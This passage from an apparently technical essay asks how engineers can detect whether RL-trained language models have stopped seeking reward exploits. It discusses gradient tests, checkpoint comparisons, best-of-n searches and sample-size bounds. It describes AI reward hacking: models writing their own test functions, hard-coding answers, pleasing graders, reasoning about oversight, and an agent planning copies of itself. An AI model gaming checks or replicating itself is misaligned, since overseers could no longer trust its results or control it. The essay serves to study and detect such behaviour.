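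Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not describe a run with shuffled rewards, a run without the reward term, or a repeat of the o3 training with different seeds. Such runs would be expensive for a model of that size, but researchers could try them on smaller ones. If the developer has kept the rollouts, researchers could also check, without new training, whether attempts that mention a grader earned more reward than other attempts at the same problem. A positive covariance would support the idea that the reward favors this reasoning, although such attempts might also succeed more often for some other reason.

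## What would show that edge-seeking has stopped

Some training programs decide automatically when a policy has finished learning, using only the reward curve. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained one policy to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, spin on the spot and hop, one behavior after another. Their program moved on to the next behavior after at least 250 million simulation steps, once the two latest windows of 50,000 episodes met these conditions:

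- The average return (total reward per episode) in the later window was at least 500.
- It differed from the earlier window's average by at most 5%.
- The difference was no larger than one standard deviation of the returns.

The researchers also watched the robot to check that the minimum return corresponded to the intended behavior.

This rule is good enough for deciding when to change tasks, but meeting it is weak evidence that optimization has ended. A policy whose return rises by 4% per window meets the 5% condition immediately, yet at that pace it would gain 48% over ten more windows. The standard-deviation condition hardly helps, because it allows changes of up to one standard deviation. With 50,000 independent episodes per window, that is more than 150 times the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is about 0.6% of one standard deviation.

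A stricter tolerance would fix that problem. But however strict the tolerance, other measurements are needed to detect a constraint that holds the policy back, an exploit too rare to affect the average, or a change in behavior that earns the same return.

### Mixed groups and the reward gradient

With GRPO, the easiest additional measurement is the share of groups that contain both successes and failures, since the reward term is zero in all other groups. Ghosh and colleagues logged the share of groups with identical rewards for this reason. That share helps distinguish a policy that has reached a stable balance from one whose advantages have vanished, since either can produce a flat curve. The share of groups with identical rewards grew during their runs, most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, where many prompts eventually gave no signal.

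If no group is mixed over many batches, the reward is not pushing the policy on those prompts at that group size. For example, a prompt with a 99% success rate produces a mixed group 15% of the time with 16 rollouts and 99% of the time with 512. In *BroRL*, Liu and colleagues could use 41% of their samples with 16 rollouts per prompt and 62% with 512. A low share of mixed groups may therefore be due more to the group size than to the policy.

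A more direct test is to compute the gradient of the reward term alone on a large, fixed set of prompts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) splits the update in this way and defines a dominance ratio:

‖g_reg‖ / (‖g_task‖ + ‖g_reg‖)

Here g_task is the gradient from the reward, and g_reg is the gradient from terms that ignore the reward, such as the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. In the earlier example of a policy that a KL penalty stopped at a 60% success rate, g_task was 0.24 and g_reg was −0.24. The total was zero, but the ratio was 0.5, which shows that the reward gradient had not vanished. A ratio near 1 can mean that the reward gradient is small or that the other terms are very large, so an engineer also needs the size of g_task.

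Sampling noise makes that size hard to measure, because a gradient estimated from a finite batch has some length even when the true gradient is zero. One solution is to estimate the gradient twice, from independent rollouts, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Their noise is unrelated, so on average the dot product equals the squared length of the true gradient. For example, if the true gradient has length 1 and the noise in each estimate has length 10, each estimate has a length of about 10, but their dot product still averages 1.

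If the product stays close to zero with enough rollouts, the reward barely pushes the current policy to change. A much better policy may still exist, but an exploit that the policy almost never samples adds almost nothing to the gradient. Razin and colleagues showed that the gradient nearly vanishes whenever all likely responses score about the same, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends their bound to a reward that includes the KL penalty.

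### Comparing checkpoints

An engineer can check whether the policy itself is still changing by computing the KL divergence between two checkpoints on fixed prompts, using responses sampled from the later one. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the policies, so the earlier test of squared changes at different intervals works here too. If checkpoints 800 steps apart differ no more than checkpoints 100 steps apart, the policy is probably fluctuating around one point on those prompts.

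Average divergence is a poor way to detect rare behavior. An exploit that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% of responses adds only about 0.0014 to the divergence, while a slight change of style that adds 0.001 per token contributes 10 over a 10,000-token response.

Engineers can also compare the network's internal activity. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues fed the same recorded situations to successive policies and matched up their hidden units, since training can rearrange units without changing what the network does. From control runs in which the robot practiced only walking, they concluded that training after performance had saturated mainly produced weak, noisy reorganization. Such change is not evidence of edge-seeking, and some of it may have come from restarting the rest of the learning system, since only the policy's weights carried over between training phases.

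Measuring several unrewarded behaviors covers more of what people care about. The engineer chooses properties that the reward does not measure, such as honesty about a restricted tool or attempts to find the grader, and tests several checkpoints on the same prompts. The engineer should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, because a small test can easily miss a real change. With 100 samples per checkpoint, a rise from 10% to 20% is only about two standard errors. False alarms are also likely when there are many measures. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

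A flat panel rules out large changes in the listed behaviors under the test conditions. The list should include the model's reasoning, because in the o3 study it became increasingly concerned with oversight while some rates of misaligned action stayed about level. Even a broad panel can miss something serious. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behaviors involved, but tests designed around past failures may not catch new ones.

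### Searching for headroom

A policy that has stopped changing may still have room to score higher. Best-of-n sampling can check for this without further training. The engineer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest training reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which actual performance first rose and then fell as n increased, because a larger search is more likely to find responses that exploit errors in the reward.

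*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same effect in experiments with a known true reward and learned proxies for it. The effect was stronger when the proxy's training labels were noisy or few. In some cases, the true reward fell from the start of the search. Best-of-n sampling can therefore reveal a high-reward exploit before training makes it common.

The method is less useful with a pass-or-fail reward. A single success earns the maximum reward, so the search finds room for improvement only on prompts where the policy often fails, and someone has to read the successes to see whether they are honest. The method also cannot detect the gain in Arbital's cauldron example, because the agent scores 1 for a success with or without copies of itself, and the copies prevent only about nine failures in 10,000 attempts.

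Best-of-n sampling is also limited to what the policy already does. Suppose an exploit requires two unusual moves, each with an independent probability of 1%. The exploit then appears on average once in 10,000 attempts, and a search of 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of finding it. A training run could find it more easily if one of the moves earned some reward by itself and became common first.

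A new training run with more exploration can therefore reach further. *BroRL* provides an example, though its scores come from held-out tests, not from the training reward:

| Training after the plateau | Math score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.69 | 52.00 |
| 535 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt | 62.02 | 52.74 |
| 191 steps with 512 rollouts per prompt | 63.03 | 54.20 |

The gains are small, but they suggest that the model still had more to learn. The researchers also raised the learning rate to suit the larger batches, so the number of rollouts was not the only difference. On a few benchmarks neither version made consistent progress, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may have been too few for some of the harder problems. Any failed search may likewise have used too few rollouts.

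A search for exploits can fail even when they exist. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to use reinforcement learning to train models to hack, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. An engineer who didn't know about the exploits might have taken these runs as evidence that the environment was secure.

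### Pushing the policy off its solution

When reward has plateaued, training may still pull the policy back after a disturbance, or it may leave the policy where it was moved. An engineer can test this by briefly fine-tuning a checkpoint to change one trait, resuming the original training and checking whether the trait changes back. A control copy should get the same fine-tuning and then train without the reward term, because a KL penalty can also pull the policy back.

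The theory of Ghosh and colleagues predicts how the return should look near a stable plateau. If e is the difference between the current reward and its resting value, then

e(t) = e(0) · exp(−λt)

where λ is the speed of the return. Suppose a push lowers the success rate from 95% to 80%, and half of that gap closes in 50 steps. Three quarters of it should then have closed after 100 steps. The return isn't always this smooth. In a simulation with one prompt and eight possible answers, the reward overshot and oscillated when the researchers updated the policy that generated the rollouts too rarely.

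This theory describes a policy only by its average reward, so it doesn't predict what happens after a push that leaves that reward unchanged. If a trait returns after a push only when the reward term is active, the reward is probably maintaining it. If the trait stays where the push left it and the average reward is unchanged, the reward probably doesn't favor either version. If the reward drops and never recovers, the policy may no longer sample its earlier solution.

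An even more informative test is fine-tuning the policy to use a suspected exploit more often, then resuming RL. If the policy uses the exploit 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples contain it. Raising the rate to 5% puts it in about 34% of groups. If the exploit then becomes more common, the plateau had lasted only because the policy rarely tried it. If training makes the exploit rare again, it probably earns less reward than the alternatives on those prompts. The test covers only exploits that someone has thought of, and the fine-tuning may also change other traits of the policy.

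### Coding runs that stayed put

The best direct evidence of edge-seeking stopping comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems, with a loophole that let the model write the function that tested its own code. When they extended their runs on an easier set of problems from 400 to 800 steps, the rates of reward hacking and of correct solutions on test problems stayed almost the same, and none of the differences were statistically significant.

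This is much better evidence than a flat reward curve because the researchers measured the exploit itself and doubled the length of training. It shows that hacking was no longer rising quickly at step 400, but a slow rise could have gone unnoticed. In the one-weight model, doubling the training time only halves the failure rate, so the rate for a policy that fails 1% of the time would change by half a percentage point.

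The result also combines runs that learned to hack with runs that didn't. Without a monitor, 60% of the runs on these problems learned to hack. Edge-seeking may have stopped in those runs because the policy had already found the exploit, and little reward pressure remains once nearly every rollout gets full reward.

The other 40% (four of the ten seeds) did not learn to hack, although the loophole remained open. Even if each run had a 53% chance of starting to hack during the extra 400 steps, there would be a 5% chance that none did. The extension therefore can't show that these policies would not have started hacking with more training.

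Wong and colleagues tested only one model, kept the KL penalty on throughout, and did not extend their other runs. They could not tell from the extension whether the reward was still pushing against the penalty, or whether the same halt would occur on harder problems.

### How many samples are enough

An exploit can be too rare for a test to find and still appear often during training. If its rate is r, the chance that n independent samples contain no example is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 1,000 samples, that chance stays above 5% for any rate up to about 0.3%. More generally, if n samples contain no example, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

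If the exploit's true rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 samples will miss it 37% of the time. A training run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each will produce it about 1,000 times, or roughly once per step, even if training does not make it more common. The next table gives the same calculation for larger tests.

| Samples without an exploit | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Exploits in the training run at that rate |
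|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,063 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 307 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

An engineer would need about 3.1 million clean samples, three times as many as the run contains, to be 95% confident that the expected number of exploits in the run is below one.

These figures assume that reviewers recognize every exploit. If they notice only half, the plausible rates double. The figures also assume that the samples are independent, but exploits often work on only a few prompts. Suppose an exploit appears in 10% of responses to 1% of prompts, so its overall rate is still 0.1%. A test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts misses it 37% of the time, while a test with ten responses to each of 100 prompts misses it 52% of the time.

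Engineers should concentrate their search on prompts that the policy usually fails, since those are where the reward favors an exploit over honest attempts.

Whether a hack spreads to other problems also matters. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank prompts by how much hacking on each one increases hacking on the others. For the highest-ranked prompt, a problem about coloring a grid, the example program contained fixed answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for every other size. Reviewing the highest-ranked prompts could reveal a hack that is still rare overall but likely to spread.

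### Three verdicts

"Edge-seeking has stopped" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

Edge-seeking has stopped under the current constraints if further training no longer moves the policy toward more extreme ways of scoring. These constraints include the KL penalty, response cap and number of rollouts. An extended run can support this conclusion if engineers measure the relevant behavior directly, as Wong and colleagues did for one exploit. The conclusion no longer holds once someone loosens a constraint.

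**Edge-seeking has stopped on this task distribution** if the reward itself no longer pushes the policy in any consistent direction on prompts like those in training. This stronger verdict requires evidence of a negligible reward gradient and no renewed movement in a constraint-release test. It depends on the mix of prompts, because new tasks that the policy sometimes fails would create new reward pressure. The verdict can be true of a policy that succeeds by cheating, even though that behavior is unacceptable.

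Edge-seeking might stop because no better strategy is within reach. No number of failed searches can prove this, because a finite sample can't rule out a better strategy that the policy produces very rarely, and a better strategy may become likely only after training has changed something else. Even a policy that has passed every test so far may have a small failure rate, and so some room to improve.

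Which exploits are within reach also depends on the model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, so a search that finds no exploits with one model is weak evidence about its successor. Proof that no exploits remain is possible in special cases, such as a game small enough to check every strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a proof that exploitability is zero would also be enough.

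### What a halt leaves unknown about the finished policy

Stopping the training run freezes the policy's weights, which ends any movement toward an edge and makes the policy look stable when an engineer compares its checkpoints. The frozen policy can still search for extreme ways to score while it works on a task, as the agent in the cauldron example does when it plans to build copies of itself.

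A halt can even occur because a policy succeeds at pleasing its grader. If such a policy earns full reward on every training task, all advantages are zero, and the reward does not push training to change what the policy aims for. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier that recognizes which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of disease. Its answers look right on the training data because the hospital happens to predict the diagnosis.

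Engineers have to test a finished policy where what the grader rewards differs from what the designers want to find out whether it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues did this by changing what models believed about their graders. Anthropic's new tests include a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking task whose goal is to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. It cannot be solved within the permitted scope, so engineers can see whether the model stops or breaks the rules to get the flag. The company says that identifying the most concerning behaviors before release remains challenging even with these additions.
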